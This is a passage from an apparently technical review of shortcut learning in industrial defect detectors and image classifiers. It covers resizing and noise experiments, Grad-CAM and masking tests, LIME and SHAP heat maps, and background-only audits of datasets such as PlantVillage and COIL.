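If a detector depends on fine patterns, removing them should affect its decisions. The researchers tested this by changing how software shrinks the images to the detector's width of 224 pixels. Images in these categories are originally 800 to 1,024 pixels wide. The original method keeps only one pixel out of every 13 to 21, so noise and fine texture survive at full strength. The replacement averages neighbouring pixels (antialiasing), which gives a cleaner picture. The researchers trained the detectors on images shrunk by the original method and tested them on images shrunk by the replacement. The experiment simulated a software change after deployment and did not involve a factory.

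When D2Neighbors' miss rate rose from 4% to 26%, as mentioned earlier, its average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The researchers also tested PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector. It divides an image into patches, converts them into features with a pre-trained encoder, and scores the image by the patch that differs most from the stored good patches. Its F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

| Detector | F1, original resizing | F1, better resizing | With blur, original resizing | With blur, better resizing |
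|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Flagging every image | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The variants of D2Neighbors support the proposed explanation. The version that uses absolute differences gives more weight to small discrepancies spread across the picture, and its performance dropped the most. On capsules, which lie on a finely textured surface, its F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.45. The version that uses fourth powers gives more weight to large, local differences, and its performance dropped the least.

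A detector can miss a defect because the image is cleaner, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose each carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. The squared distance between two images of identical bottles is then about 150,528 × 2 × 0.05² = 753, all from noise. A stain that changes 500 pixels by 0.4 in each of the three colours adds 500 × 3 × 0.4² = 240. Good bottles score about 753 and stained ones about 993, so a threshold of 870 separates them.

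When the resizing method changes, it removes the noise from new images but not from the stored ones, so half the noise contribution disappears. Good bottles now score about 376 and stained ones about 616, and the detector passes them all. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary by the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, describes the same effect, in which less noise can lead a detector to treat every item as normal.

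In this example the stain still adds 240 points, so lowering the threshold to 500 would solve the problem. Real noise and texture are less even, so a new threshold might recover only part of the loss. F1 and the miss rate depend on the threshold, so they cannot show how much it would have recovered. The area under the ROC curve does not depend on a threshold and would have helped to distinguish a badly placed threshold from a real loss of discrimination.

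The example also stretches the idea of a shortcut, because the noise does not predict which bottles are stained. It adds the same amount to every score, and the harm arises because the threshold was set for scores that include the noise. Kauffmann and colleagues use "Clever Hans effect" for any correct result that rests largely on irrelevant features, which is broader than relying on a spurious correlation with the label. The consequence for an engineer is similar, since ordinary test images reveal neither problem.

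### How good the detectors were to begin with

The bottom row of the table gives a baseline for the F1 values. Bergmann and colleagues list 403 defective and 100 good test images in these five categories, so flagging every image gives an average F1 of 0.88. D2Neighbors scored only slightly higher than that before the change and lower afterwards. Its original F1 of 0.92 and miss rate of 4% imply a precision of about 0.88. If the averages are treated as coming from one pool of images, the detector wrongly flagged roughly half of the good items even under the original conditions. That many false alarms would have ruled it out for factory use, but it is useful here because its simple formula makes the cause of the failure easy to trace.

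The PatchCore result is more relevant to practice, though its initial F1 was also low. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the shortfall from published values mainly to the crude resizing. On capsules it scored 0.90, no better than flagging every capsule. The largest loss was on toothbrushes, a category with 42 test images, where F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.64. The researchers' hypothesis for this category is that PatchCore's encoder responds strongly to the general pattern of bristles, and that antialiasing made the thin bent bristles that marked a defective brush too faint to register.

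Tests on other encoders make it more plausible that the choice of encoder can determine which details affect a model's output. The researchers built classifiers of truck photographs on several encoders and inserted the same kind of logo into every test image. Accuracy with CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions, fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. With two encoders trained without captions, accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. When the researchers removed the ten internal feature maps of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy on the images with logos returned to 85.0%. An inspection model built on CLIP might be similarly sensitive to printed labels. Ramos and colleagues found that encoders also retain traces of image processing.

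### Blurring as a repair

To make the anomaly detectors less sensitive to fine patterns, Kauffmann and colleagues retrained each one with an 11-by-11-pixel blur filter in front of it. The filter blurred every image, both in training and in use. With the better resizing, the F1 of D2Neighbors rose from 0.80 to 0.93 and that of PatchCore from 0.85 to 0.96. PatchCore also improved under the original conditions, from 0.92 to 0.97, so on these categories the fine detail had hurt its detection more than it helped.

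The researchers chose this fix knowing which change it had to withstand. It does not obviously protect against a brighter lamp or a displaced fixture, which alter the coarse patterns that a blur preserves. It could also hide very fine defects, because 11 pixels at this image size correspond to about 40 to 50 pixels in the original photograph, much wider than a hairline crack.

A simpler precaution is to use the same resizing code in training and in production. The *Resize* page in the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, warns that the function gives slightly different results for different types of input, and that this can significantly change a network's performance. A user of Edge Impulse, which sells tools for running models on small devices, reported such a mismatch in the forum thread *Different results with FOMO-AD*. Anomaly scores differed between development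 and the device, and the company traced the difference to two implementations of resizing. The scores were still fairly close, so a mismatch does not always cause a failure as large as the one in the simulation.

Other processing choices affect detection scores even when they are the same in training and testing. *Tailored Transformation Invariance for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports an average detection score of 91.22 with one combination of settings for normalisation, pooling, aspect ratio and interpolation, and 96.34 with the opposite combination. A difference in score between two detectors can therefore reflect their processing code as much as their design.

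### Hazelnuts and screws

Relevance propagation requires access to a model's internal calculations. In *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) used two explanation methods that need only the model's inputs and outputs. They tested a detector on images of hazelnuts and screws from MVTec AD. The detector uses an autoencoder trained against a second network, which learns to tell real images from reconstructions. It scores each image by the largest pixel difference between the image and its reconstruction. It labelled 99 of 110 hazelnut images correctly (90%) and 128 of 160 screw images (80%), whereas flagging every screw image as defective would have been correct for 74%. The detector's figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold on the same test images.

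The explanation method LIME divided each image into 100 segments, replaced random selections of them with the corresponding parts of the reconstruction, and fitted a linear model to the effect on the output. The other method, SHAP, also replaced regions, but it found them by repeatedly subdividing the image and credited each with its average effect across many combinations. Rashid and colleagues ran 5,000 replacements per image. They measured the overlap between the highlighted area and the anomaly's true outline, using whichever cut-off gave the best overlap for that image. This choice of cut-off favours the heat maps, which makes a poor overlap more notable.

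Both methods correctly located a small crack on one hazelnut. On another hazelnut, with a cut in its shell, both missed the cut and highlighted the top of the nut, which the network had reconstructed poorly. The researchers also show four screws that the detector had correctly flagged, although the heat maps were strongest in undamaged areas. On one screw, both methods gave low values to the damaged thread. The researchers selected these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such cases are.

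Part of the error came from the explanations. On a hazelnut with a small hole, LIME highlighted the border of the nut. When the researchers used the true outline to draw the segments, LIME located the hole better, although the detector had not changed.

Another problem is that LIME and SHAP were explaining the mean squared difference over the whole image, whereas the detector decides by the largest difference at a single pixel. A faint mismatch along the entire edge of a screw can dominate the mean while one bright pixel in the damaged thread triggers the alarm. The heat map would then point to the edge, even though the detector had flagged the screw because of its damage. The position of the brightest pixel in the difference map would have explained each decision more directly.

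### Changing the image to check the map

An experiment with a different kind of model shows how far an attention map can diverge from the model's decision. *Deciding Without Pointing* (Lee, 2026) studied Clef-flash, which takes an image and a question, such as whether a part has a visible defect, and returns a probability for each answer. The model was not trained on defect-free images of the product. Lee extracted the attention map of the component that makes the decision and tested how well it separated defective pixels from the rest on MVTec AD. The map records how strongly that component draws on each part of the image. It scored 0.391, where 0.5 is chance, while assuming that defects are in the middle of the image scored 0.760.

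The model's decisions depended on the defect, even though the attention map pointed away from it and made the model appear to be right for the wrong reason. Lee tested this by replacing the defective region of each image with the matching region of a defect-free image. After the replacement, 76.2% of the images that the model had flagged changed to "not defective", compared with 3.4% when Lee replaced equally large regions chosen at random elsewhere.

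A map can also match the defects without showing what the model used. Another attention map, from the main body of the same network, matched the defects well, with a score of 0.863, but its values had almost no correlation (0.03) with how much the decision changed when Lee replaced each part of the image. A match with the defect's outline, which the Clever Hans score measures, is therefore poor evidence of what a model used unless the map has passed a separate test. This result does not refute the findings on density estimation or D2Neighbors, because those came from relevance propagation, which is different from attention. Replacement has limits too, because a pasted patch may introduce foreign patterns to which the model responds.

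By this standard, the resizing experiment is stronger evidence than the heat maps from 2020 or those of the hazelnuts and screws. The frequency analysis identified a feature, and when the researchers removed it, missed defects rose as predicted. The analysis also did not need defect outlines, which few factories have for their own products. An overlap score requires these outlines and is undefined for good items, so it cannot explain why a detector raises false alarms.

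Explanation methods still limit these studies. Relevance propagation needs rules suited to each model's structure, and researchers are still extending those rules. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) extends them to nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines by rewriting these models as equivalent neural networks. LIME and SHAP work with any model, but their maps depend on how the user divides the image and what replaces the removed parts. To measure how often any of these methods finds a real shortcut, researchers need images in which they have planted one.

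## Heat-map and masking studies of defect classifiers

Researchers who suspect that a defect classifier relies on a shortcut usually compute a heat map of the image regions that contributed to a prediction, or mask (cover) part of the image and see whether the prediction changes.

The usual heat map for classifiers is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). According to *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection* (2026), inspection researchers use such maps mainly to check a classifier after training, or as rough defect outlines for training another model. The second use is risky because if the classifier relies on a printed tag, the other model will learn to outline tags.

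### How Grad-CAM works

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps. Each is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. The last layers combine these grids into a score for each class. Grad-CAM usually starts from the final set of feature maps, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on:

1. Run the image through the network and take the score *s* of the class to explain, such as "defective", before the network converts scores into probabilities.
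2. Calculate the gradients, which measure how much *s* would change if each cell of each feature map changed slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all the cells of feature map *h*ₖ. This gives its weight, αₖ.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them up and set negative values to zero, so that the heat map is max(0, Σₖ αₖ*h*ₖ). Then enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

Suppose the grid has four cells and there are three feature maps. The first responds to cracks and has the value 4 at the top left, where there is a crack. The second responds to printed characters and has the value 3 at the bottom right, where there is a tag. The third responds to smooth metal and has the value 5 at the top right. All other values are zero. If the weights for "defective" are 0.5, 2 and −1, the heat map shows 2 at the crack and 6 at the tag. The smooth metal would get −5, but the last step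 sets it to zero, so the heat map doesn't show this evidence against a defect.

Some networks average each feature map and pass the averages to a single final layer. In these networks, the Grad-CAM values before clipping add up to the score, apart from a constant. In networks with more layers after the feature maps, Grad-CAM is only an approximation.

The maps are also coarse. One network examined in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) reduced a 64-by-64-pixel image to a 2-by-2 grid, so a heat map could show little more than which quarter of the image mattered. A cell's value can also depend on pixels well outside the area it covers, so a bright patch over a part may partly reflect the background beside it.

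### Covering the defect

In a masking test, a researcher covers the defect with black, a blur or a patch of undamaged surface and runs the network again. If the output changes from "defective" to "good", something in the covered area probably affected the output. Covering any area might have the same effect, so a control is necessary. Lee's control was to replace equally large regions elsewhere in the image.

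An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret. The linear rule derived earlier flags a part when *x*₁ + 4*x*₂ is positive, where *x*₁ measures the crack and *x*₂ the background. For a typical defective part both are 1, so the score is 5. Perfectly hiding the crack changes *x*₁ to −1 and the score to 3, so the rule still flags the part. The rule uses the crack, since the score fell, but the background alone is enough for that verdict. Researchers should therefore record the score as well as the verdict.

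A classifier may also be using a shortcut when hiding the crack changes its verdict. If the crack has a weight of 1 and the background 0.8, hiding the crack lowers the score from 1.8 to −0.2 and reverses the verdict.

Masking can also test a heat map. The researcher removes pixels, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and plots how the network's output changes. If the map is faithful, meaning that it ranks pixels by their real influence, the class probability drops quickly.

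### Circuit boards

Arrighi, Barbon Junior and Pellegrino (2023) combined these tests in *Explainable Automated Anomaly Recognition in Failure Analysis*. They trained a network to recognise faulty printed circuit boards from photographs labelled only as faulty or not, with no record of where the fault was. They then computed heat maps with methods based on class activation mapping, the family that includes Grad-CAM, and found that the maps did not align well with the faulty connectors.

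This could have meant that the network did not use the connectors or that the maps misrepresented which features it used. A faithfulness check showed that the maps often missed the features that affected the network's decision. The researchers then masked the faulty connectors, and the predictions did not change significantly.

The masking result is the strongest evidence because it does not depend on the unreliable heat maps. Arrighi and colleagues conclude from it that the network may not have learned to base its predictions on the actual failures. They recommend more complex techniques such as object detection, in which the training labels also mark where objects are.

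The experiment does not show what the network used instead. It could have been the type of board, the lighting or a component that often appears alongside bad connectors. It is also possible that the network used no shortcut, because one that had learned to recognise damaged connectors might treat the mask as damage too. Replacing each faulty connector with a picture of a sound one would help to distinguish the two explanations.

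### Power-grid insulators

In the circuit-board study, people compared the heat maps with the faults. This is impractical for drone surveys, which produce thousands of images. In *Automated Processing of eXplainable Artificial Intelligence Outputs in Deep Learning Models*, Floreale, Baraldi and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to pick out unusual heat maps for human review.

The images show insulator shells, the discs that make up a power-line insulator. Of these shells, 13,336 were healthy, 2,564 had flashover damage (marks left by an electrical discharge across the surface) and 1,204 were broken. The researchers trained two classifiers, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV3 Small, on 70% of the images and kept all shells from the same insulator on the same side of the split. Both classifiers were about 91% accurate, compared with about 78% for labeling every shell healthy.

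The second model is an anomaly detector that takes Grad-CAM maps as input instead of photographs, with a separate detector for each fault class and classifier. It converts each map into a point in a ten-dimensional space. Training pulls the maps of correctly classified images towards a central point and pushes those of misclassified images away from it. A correctly classified image at distance *d* from the centre adds *d*² to the loss, while a misclassified one adds 10/*d*². In use, the system flags any image whose map is further from the centre than a threshold.

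One illustration of the result uses 49 images that EfficientNet-B0 classified as flashover, 16 of them wrongly. Among the 35 maps closest to the centre, 20% came from misclassified images. The share rose to 50% at medium distances and 100% at the largest. The errors included a healthy shell with misleading colours and another with reflected sunlight.

The shell in one correctly classified image had flashover damage, but strong reflections made it barely visible, and the heat map highlighted the printed ID tag instead. Floreale and colleagues present this as a correct classification based on a shortcut. The evidence is a single heat map, and masking the tag would have tested the claim directly. The network could not have succeeded by memorising which insulators were damaged, because the researchers split the data by insulator. It more likely mistook the dark printing for a burn mark.

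The threshold determines whether the system would have flagged the ID-tag image for review. The researchers set the threshold at 1.9, favouring precision to keep the reviewers' workload low. At that setting, the system flagged three wrong verdicts and no correct ones among the 49 images, so it would have let the ID-tag image through. At a threshold of 0.2, it would have flagged ten wrong verdicts and ten correct ones.

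The table shows averages over five rounds of testing. The gain is the rise in accuracy among images the classifier assigned to the fault class, if reviewers correct every error among the flagged images. The last column shows the estimated gain from reviewing the same number of randomly chosen images, based on each classifier's error rate for the class.

| Classifier and class | Gain (percentage points) | Images reviewed | Errors found | Gain from random review |
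|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, flashover | 8.5 | 19% | 33% | 4.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0, broken | 6.4 | 11% | 24% | 1.5 |
| MobileNetV3, flashover | 9.9 | 15% | 33% | 2.4 |
| MobileNetV3, broken | 7.3 | 15% | 44% | 2.7 |

On average, accuracy on the two fault classes rose by 8 percentage points, and people had to review 15% of the images. Random review would have gained about 3 points, so the heat maps contain useful information about errors. But the results varied widely. For flashover with EfficientNet-B0, the standard deviation of the gain was 8.1 points, almost as large as the gain.

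The study's comparison method was a faithfulness score, which covers a random fifth of the image 10,000 times and measures how well the changes in the classifier's output match the heat map. It was usually less efficient, and in one case it sent 92% of the images for review. A simpler alternative, which needs no heat maps, would be to review the images the classifier is least confident about.

The system also misses two kinds of error. It checks only images that the classifier has assigned to a fault class, so it misses damaged shells classified as healthy. The two classifiers failed to recognise 26% and 31% of the flashover shells as such. The system also looks for unusual heat maps, but when a classifier regularly relies on a shortcut, the resulting heat maps are typical. If most damaged shells in the training images had carried tags, maps that highlighted tags would have clustered at the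 centre, and the system would have treated a map of real damage as the anomaly.

### Sugar beet leaves

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) gives an older laboratory example of such a regular shortcut. The researchers tried to detect Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease, in sugar beet. They cut discs two centimetres wide from healthy and infected leaves, placed them on agar (a nutrient gel) and imaged them on five consecutive days. Their hyperspectral camera recorded many narrow bands of wavelengths from 380 to 1,010 nanometres, well beyond visible red. The dataset had 2,410 samples, 504 of them healthy.

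A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached a balanced accuracy of 99%, which the researchers found suspicious because the task is hard. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The researchers computed Grad-CAM maps for the test images and grouped similar ones automatically. In the two main patterns, the evidence covered large areas of the leaf for healthy samples and lay on the agar for infected ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots.

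The researchers then measured the light reflected by the agar and found that it differed between healthy and infected samples. This confirmed, independently of the heat maps, that the agar contained a usable cue. They had kept all five days' images of each disc on the same side of the split, but this could not expose the shortcut because the agar differed between healthy and infected samples on both sides.

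To correct the network, they retrained it with a penalty on explanations outside the leaf. A plant biologist had decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis. In simplified form, the new loss is

loss = classification error + λ₁ Σ (*A* × *g*)² + λ₂ Σ θ².

Here *g* is the gradient of the network's log-probabilities with respect to a cell in the last convolutional layer, and *A* is 1 on the background and 0 on the leaf. The middle term therefore grows when small changes in background cells would affect the output. The last term penalizes large weights θ, as is standard. The researchers set λ₁ to 20 after inspecting the resulting heat maps.

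After retraining, the maps highlighted only the leaf, and for infected samples the highlighted areas often coincided with the spots. But the penalty acts on the same gradients that Grad-CAM uses to build its maps, so better maps were to be expected, and the researchers also needed a test that did not depend on the maps. They had no images without the agar cue, so they replaced the background of the test images with a uniform value in each wavelength band.

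| Test images | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The figures are balanced accuracies, so the original network did no better than chance in the last row. The retrained network did better on both sets of altered images, which is good evidence that it relied less on the agar. Its accuracy still fell by 8 to 13 points when the background changed. It may still have relied partly on the agar, since cells over the leaf can also respond to nearby background, or the artificial backgrounds may have disrupted it in other ways.

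The method worked less well on ordinary colour images. Balanced accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but the network continued to use the background at every value of λ₁ the researchers tried, from 0.1 to 1,000. They suggest that the hyperspectral network could switch to differences in the leaf at wavelengths that colour images do not contain. To stop relying on a shortcut, a network needs enough information in the object itself as well as a penalty.

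Schramowski and colleagues also tried a method that does not use gradients. They added copies of training images with the irrelevant part changed and the label kept. They tested this on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner, whose shade depended on the label in training but was random in testing. A simple network scored 48% on the test images. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, which matched the result with a gradient penalty.

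In another test, pictures of horses had a source tag in the corner. Penalising the model for using the tag lowered its accuracy from 78% to 73%. A team that chooses models by their ordinary test score would reject this fix.

### Maps that fell on the defect

In other inspection studies, the highlighted areas matched the defects. *SolderNet* (Gunraj, Guerrier and colleagues, 2023) classified 2,690 microscope images of solder joints, 1,644 of them defective. Its best network was 91.1% accurate. The network passed defective joints as good in 3.9% of all test images, or about 6% of the defective joints. The study used GSInquire, a method that outlines the parts of an image that affect the output. In the examples shown, it outlined solder that had not bonded properly, a splash of solder beside a well-formed joint, an embedded fibre and a damaged pad. The splash is the most informative example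 because the outline left out the joint itself.

Bundscherer, Schmitt and Bocklet (2024), in *Machine Learning in Industrial Quality Control of Glass Bottle Prints*, used images from a running production line. Experts labelled 800 bottles and found only 83 unacceptable prints, so the researchers trained and tested on these and 83 good ones. Their best network was 87% accurate. They report that Grad-CAM maps from another network, which was 86% accurate, correlated with the actual defects, and they show one that highlights a smeared letter W. They also averaged the maps of all the bad prints to find the areas where the printing stencil needed attention.

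The evidence is more mixed for aircraft parts made from strips of carbon fibre. In *Explainability of deep learning classifier decisions for optical detection of manufacturing defects*, Meister, Wermes and colleagues (2021) classified height scans of the material into five types of defect and a defect-free class. Heat maps from a variant called Guided Grad-CAM, which adds finer detail, matched gaps, overlaps and foreign bodies well, but wrinkles and twists only partly. The maps highlighted some areas on defect-free scans, possibly because of traces left by image processing.

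The researchers then set the most important pixels to zero and measured the change in the network's output. For most classes, removing the top 1% had a large effect, which supports the maps. It did not have a large effect for foreign bodies, although that was one of the classes in which the map had matched the defect well.

These studies show that classifiers do not always rely on artefacts, but not how often they do. The solder and bottle researchers presented selected examples and did not mask the highlighted areas. A numerical measure of how well the map matches the defect would be more informative than a few pictures. *Explaining Defect Detection with Saliency Maps* proposes one for steel plates, based on the distance between the two. Grad-CAM was among the three best-scoring methods. Even so, Lee's experiment showed that such a match is weak evidence of what a network used.

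How the researchers collected the images may partly explain the good results. In the solder, bottle and fibre studies, each team used the same imaging set-up for good and defective items, so the equipment was unlikely to become a cue.

In *Diagnosing Shortcut Learning in CNN-Based Photovoltaic Fault Recognition from RGB Images*, Diaconu (2026) trained five networks to distinguish clean solar panels from dusty, snow-covered, damaged and soiled ones. The 875 pictures came from many online sources and had varied backgrounds and angles. Diaconu examined the networks with three explanation methods, including one that covers parts of the image in turn. The classes for clean and damaged panels were particularly vulnerable to cues from the surroundings. ResNet50 was the most accurate network, but EfficientNetB0 showed the most consistent evidence of relying on the panel. If the explanations are right,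 an engineer choosing between these two on accuracy alone would have chosen the one that relied less consistently on the panel.

### How the mask affects the result

Masking changes the image itself, so it can show that a region affects the output. A Grad-CAM map only estimates this from the network's response to the original image. But a mask also adds something to the image. A black rectangle, for example, has sharp edges that the network may never have encountered in training, in which case the change in output combines the loss of the defect with the effect of the rectangle.

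The fibre-placement study shows a sign of this problem. When Meister and colleagues removed 8% or more of the pixels, deleting those that Guided Grad-CAM ranked highest changed the output less than deleting pixels at random. Random deletion may have disrupted the whole image by scattering thousands of zeros across it, whereas deleting the top-ranked pixels left a compact hole and the rest intact. This explanation is more plausible than the map being worse than chance. The sugar beet results also depended on the replacement, as the same network scored 81% with one artificial background and 50% with another.

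Jia and colleagues tested how much this choice matters on wafer maps, which show the working and failed chips on a disc of silicon. They used a public dataset with about 173,000 labelled maps and deleted pixels in the order given by each explanation. They measured the area under the deletion curve, where a lower value means the network's confidence fell faster. Three networks explained with Grad-CAM scored between 0.43 and 0.53. A fourth, explained with a method based on its attention weights, scored 0.21. When they replaced the deleted pixels with a blur instead of zeros, the order of the networks reversed.

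Zero is an especially odd replacement value on a wafer map because it represents the area outside the wafer. Setting a failed chip to zero makes a hole in the wafer instead of turning the chip into a working one. The nearest equivalent in a photograph would be to cut the defect out of the part.

Jia and colleagues also tried RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of the image and gives high values to regions that tend to be visible when the network's output score is high. With RISE, all four networks scored about 0.1 on the comparison measure, so much of the earlier difference came from the explanation methods rather than the networks. RISE has an advantage here because both it and the measure work by covering pixels, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a single type of heat map.

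A misleading map can also make people trust a sound model less. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people the predictions of a simulated system as it learned a simple rule. Those who saw explanations that settled on a wrong rule trusted the system less than those who saw correct explanations or none, although the predictions were the same.

Researchers can repeat a masking test with several replacements, preferably including a realistic patch of undamaged surface, and accept a finding only if it holds for all of them. They can also cover areas of the same size and shape elsewhere on the part. In *Cross-evaluation of a parallel operating SVM*, Meister, Wermes and colleagues (2021) instead ran a second classifier, based on hand-designed measurements of the defect, alongside the neural network and compared those measurements with the pixels that mattered to the network. This avoids masks,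 but engineers must know in advance which measurements define the defect.

### Artefacts that cover the whole image

Masking works best for a shortcut with a definite location, such as an ID tag. Suppose that all the defective parts in a dataset were photographed with a camera that had a slight blue cast. Covering a crack, or any other small area, might remove the cast from only 1% of the pixels, so the network's verdict would stay the same. A researcher could correctly conclude that the verdict did not depend on the crack, but would not find any region that it did depend on. The result from the circuit boards is compatible with a cue of this kind.

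Larger masks do not necessarily help, since Ramos and colleagues found traces of the camera even in pictures that were almost entirely blank.

A heat map can be even more misleading when a shortcut feature overlaps the defect. For example, a feature map that responds to bluish edges has its highest values where the edges are strongest, which may be along the crack. Grad-CAM would then highlight the crack, and the network would appear to have learned to recognise it, even if it flagged the part only because of the colour. Sensor noise creates the same difficulty because it is present throughout the image, including at the defect.

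To test for such a cue, a researcher has to change it across the whole image and leave the defect as it is, for example by correcting the colour, adding noise or changing the resizing method, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with anomaly detectors. The researcher must therefore already suspect a particular cue. Experiments that plant artefacts on purpose can test whether heat maps help researchers suspect an artefact that nobody has guessed.

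## Dataset audits: what the background and the camera give away

A dataset audit needs only the labelled images, whereas heat maps and masks require a trained model to test. The auditor removes the part from every image, trains a classifier on what remains and compares its accuracy with chance. If the classifier still predicts which parts were defective better than chance, some artefact in the images predicts the label, and a model trained on the full images could use it as a shortcut.

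Most published audits of this kind used images of leaves, animals, household objects or everyday scenes, not factory images. Audits of industrial datasets have mostly looked for near-identical images shared between the training and test sets.

### What counts as chance

A classifier that guesses among *K* equally common classes is right 1/*K* of the time. Inspection classes are rarely equally common, so the auditor has to compare accuracy with the share of the most common class or use balanced accuracy.

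A background-only classifier can also score above 50% by chance. On 100 independent test images from two equal classes, the score of a guessing classifier has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so a background-only score of 57% is weak evidence that the background predicts the label. On 1,000 images the standard deviation is 1.6 points, and 57% would be strong evidence. An auditor can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure to see what it scores when the labels are unrelated to the images.

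### Eight pixels from PlantVillage

PlantVillage, a public collection from 2015, contains 54,305 photographs of single leaves from 14 crops. Each of its 38 classes pairs a crop with a disease or the label "healthy". The photographers picked the leaves, laid them on a grey or black background and photographed them outdoors with one digital camera, on sunny and cloudy days. Researchers have reported networks with accuracies above 98% on these images. Noyan (2022) recounts in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* that one such network's accuracy fell from 99% to 31% on pictures from other online sources.

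Noyan reduced every PlantVillage image from 65,536 pixels to eight, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. He trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the reduced images, and it classified 49.0% of the rest correctly. Noyan puts chance at 2.6%, or one in 38. As a control, he repeated the procedure on handwritten digits, which have uniform backgrounds, and accuracy was 11.7%, compared with 10% for guessing.

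The 2.6% chance rate assumes equal classes, but PlantVillage's classes differ in size. The largest, oranges with citrus greening, has about 5,500 images, so a classifier that always chose it would be right about 10% of the time. The model using only eight pixels still scored almost five times that. Some of those pixels may show leaf instead of background, since a large leaf can reach the edge of the frame, and the plant itself would then account for part of the score.

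Differences between cameras cannot explain the result, because the photographers used only one camera. More likely causes are the daylight, the exposure and the background sheet, which could have differed between classes if the photographers worked through the leaves one class at a time.

Cutting out the background may not remove the bias, because the light that falls on the sheet also falls on the leaf. To test this, Noyan trained classifiers on a single number, a measure of the blur in each picture. They scored 11.7% using the blur of the whole image, 10.8% using that of the background and 10.0% using that of the leaf alone. Noyan concludes that the bias remains after the background is removed. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is thin, because all three scores are close to what always guessing the largest class would give. Measured blur on the leaf also depends on the leaf's texture,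 which disease can change.

Adding images from other sources can make the problem worse. Noyan examined an extended version of the dataset with 58 classes: 28 came only from the laboratory, 18 only from the field and 12 from both. A network that can tell laboratory images from field images can rule out many classes without using any signs of disease. The dataset of line and bench photographs described earlier has the same flaw.

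### Blank patches

The computer scientist Lior Shamir has run background-only tests on many kinds of image. When he removed the cells from microscopy images, classification results were very similar to those with the cells present, as Model and Shamir (2015) report in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*. The classifiers that biologists had tested on such images may therefore have been responding to differences in how each class was imaged.

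Model and Shamir then audited nine datasets for object recognition. From the centre of each image, they cut a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, which is too small for a person to recognise the object. Software computed 2,885 measurements of each patch, such as texture, edges and brightness, and kept the most informative 15%. It then assigned the patch to the class with the most similar training patches. They repeated this with 20 different random splits. The table gives six of the nine results.

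| Dataset | How its makers got the images | Accuracy on patches | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-20 | Controlled set-up | 81.1% | 5% |
| COIL-100 | Controlled set-up | 70.6% | 1% |
| NEC Animals | Controlled set-up | 33.7% | 1.7% |
| Caltech 101 | Many sources | 4.5% | 1% |
| SUN2012 | Many sources | 7.2% | 2.6% |
| PASCAL | Many sources | 7.6% | 5.3% |

The two highest scores are the least informative about backgrounds. The makers of COIL photographed each object on a turntable and removed the background, so a patch from the centre shows the object's own surface, whose brightness and texture can legitimately distinguish a pale cup from a dark block. In *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024) took patches from a corner instead, and a neural network scored 27.8% on COIL-20. The classifiers differ, but the comparison suggests that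 much of the 81.1% score came from the objects.

NEC Animals retains its background, so Model and Shamir could repeat the test with patches from the bottom right corner, which contained no part of the animal and all look alike to a person. They again report 33.7%, and 45.5% with larger patches of 200 by 200 pixels.

Another of their experiments tested whether the patches contained a general cue, by training the classifier to separate cars from animals on patches from one dataset and testing it on patches from another. The classifier was right 63% to 73% of the time within a dataset but only 48% to 52% of the time across datasets, where chance is 50%. The cues that distinguished the patches were therefore specific to each dataset.

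The controlled collections did worst, even though controlled imaging is supposed to keep artefacts out. A fixed lamp and camera remove most differences within a session, but if each class is photographed in a separate session, the few differences that remain line up with the labels. Pictures from thousands of photographers vary much more, but most of that variation is unrelated to the class. Inspection images resemble the controlled collections, so the order in which a team photographs good and defective parts matters as much as the quality of its rig.

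Erukude and colleagues also describe two later audits by Dhar and Shamir. On a collection of faces, a network given only a blank corner of each image identified the person 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% by chance. On pictures from inside the digestive tract, it identified the class 30.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

### When no background is left to test

A close-up of rolled steel or fabric fills the whole frame, so there is no blank corner to crop out. For such images, Erukude and colleagues propose training and testing a network on the original images, then again on images smoothed with a median filter, split into coarse and fine detail with a wavelet transform, or both. If accuracy stays the same or rises, they treat this as a warning that the network may be relying on traces of the imaging process, because they expect the transforms to damage those traces less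 than the visible content.

The wavelet transform lowered accuracy from 59% to 50% and from 85% to 73% on two collections of photographs from many sources. Accuracy stayed at 100% on COIL-20 and rose from 70% to 80% on a small set of faces.

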